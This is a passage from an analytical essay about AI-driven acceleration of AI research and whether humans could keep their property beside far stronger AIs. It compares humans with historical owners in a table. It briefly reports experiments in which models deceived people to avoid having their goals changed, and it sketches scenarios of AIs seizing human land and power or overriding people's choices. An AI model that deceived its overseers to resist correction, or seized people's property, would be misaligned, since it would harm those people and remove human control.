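That evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its central finding was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the earlier period was March 2024 to October 2025, and the likely range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier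 pace.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

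Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. METR's finding doesn't measure r with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's supply kept growing. But it shows that the feedback loop is already operating, and it makes Assadi's 5–10% look low.

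Fast progress could still leave many AIs competing rather than one in charge. Several companies have models of broadly similar ability, which fits Assadi's picture of many competing AIs. But a company whose AI speeds up its research can widen its lead. If it starts three months ahead and improves twice as fast as its rival, after a year it will be 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace.

Speed is a problem for Assadi's proposal even if many AIs advance together. Legislatures would have to let AIs own property, and the AIs would then need time to earn enough to care about keeping the system. American states took decades to give married women control of their property and earnings. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, most countries probably won't have decided by then whether AIs can own property.

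### How humans compare with earlier owners

The ratings below are judgments and treat humans as a single group. The middle column describes a world where AIs still need people to run factories, power stations and armies.

| Source of protection | While AIs still need people | Once AIs can do all the work | Similar owners in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Strong | Weak, apart from sabotage | Native nations facing a growing United States |
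| Usefulness | Strong but falling | Little or none | England's Jewish lenders before 1290 |
| Votes | Strong | Weak, unless elected governments still control the AIs | Pensioners |
| Kinship or care | Uncertain | Could be decisive, but uncertain | Children with guardians |
| Shared future position | Weak | Moderate at best, if AIs expect to become obsolete | The old, among people who will grow old |
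| Difficulty of singling them out | Weak | Weak | The Cherokee in Georgia |
| Little worth taking | Weak, since humans own almost everything | Weak for land and energy, stronger for personal belongings | English commoners when farm prices rose |

Care is the hardest to rate because developers can try to train it into AIs, which nobody could do with Georgia's settlers. Assadi thinks this is working so far, but expects AIs' values to drift as people build and copy new versions. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models deceived people to avoid having their goals changed. Care also might not protect ownership. AIs that loved humans might manage everyone's property for them, as guardians do, and decide that some people would be happier without a car or a say in how to invest their savings.

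Human property could become more or less valuable. Assadi points out that people's bodies contain only a tiny part of the matter they control, so an AI that wanted raw materials would gain little by killing them. It would gain far more by taking the land, mines and power stations they own. If AIs could easily get energy and materials elsewhere, perhaps in space, human property might become like the poor land that nobody bothered to take. But AIs would probably start on Earth, where humans already own the best sites.

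Hanson's retiree has more protection than humans would have beside far stronger AIs. Retired people can vote, have younger relatives, and live among workers who expect to retire. Humans would have none of these protections by default, and the possible substitutes, AIs caring about humans and AIs expecting to become obsolete themselves, are both uncertain. Without them, humans would be closer to the commoners, who had no power to refuse when their land became more valuable.

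For now, humans are more like the old farmers who still held their land and could set terms before handing it over, because humans still own the chips and power stations and can refuse to build stronger AIs. The farmers could rely on a manor court that neither they nor their heirs controlled to enforce their terms. But once AIs were far stronger, a human court could not enforce terms against them, and humans would have to depend on other AIs to do it.
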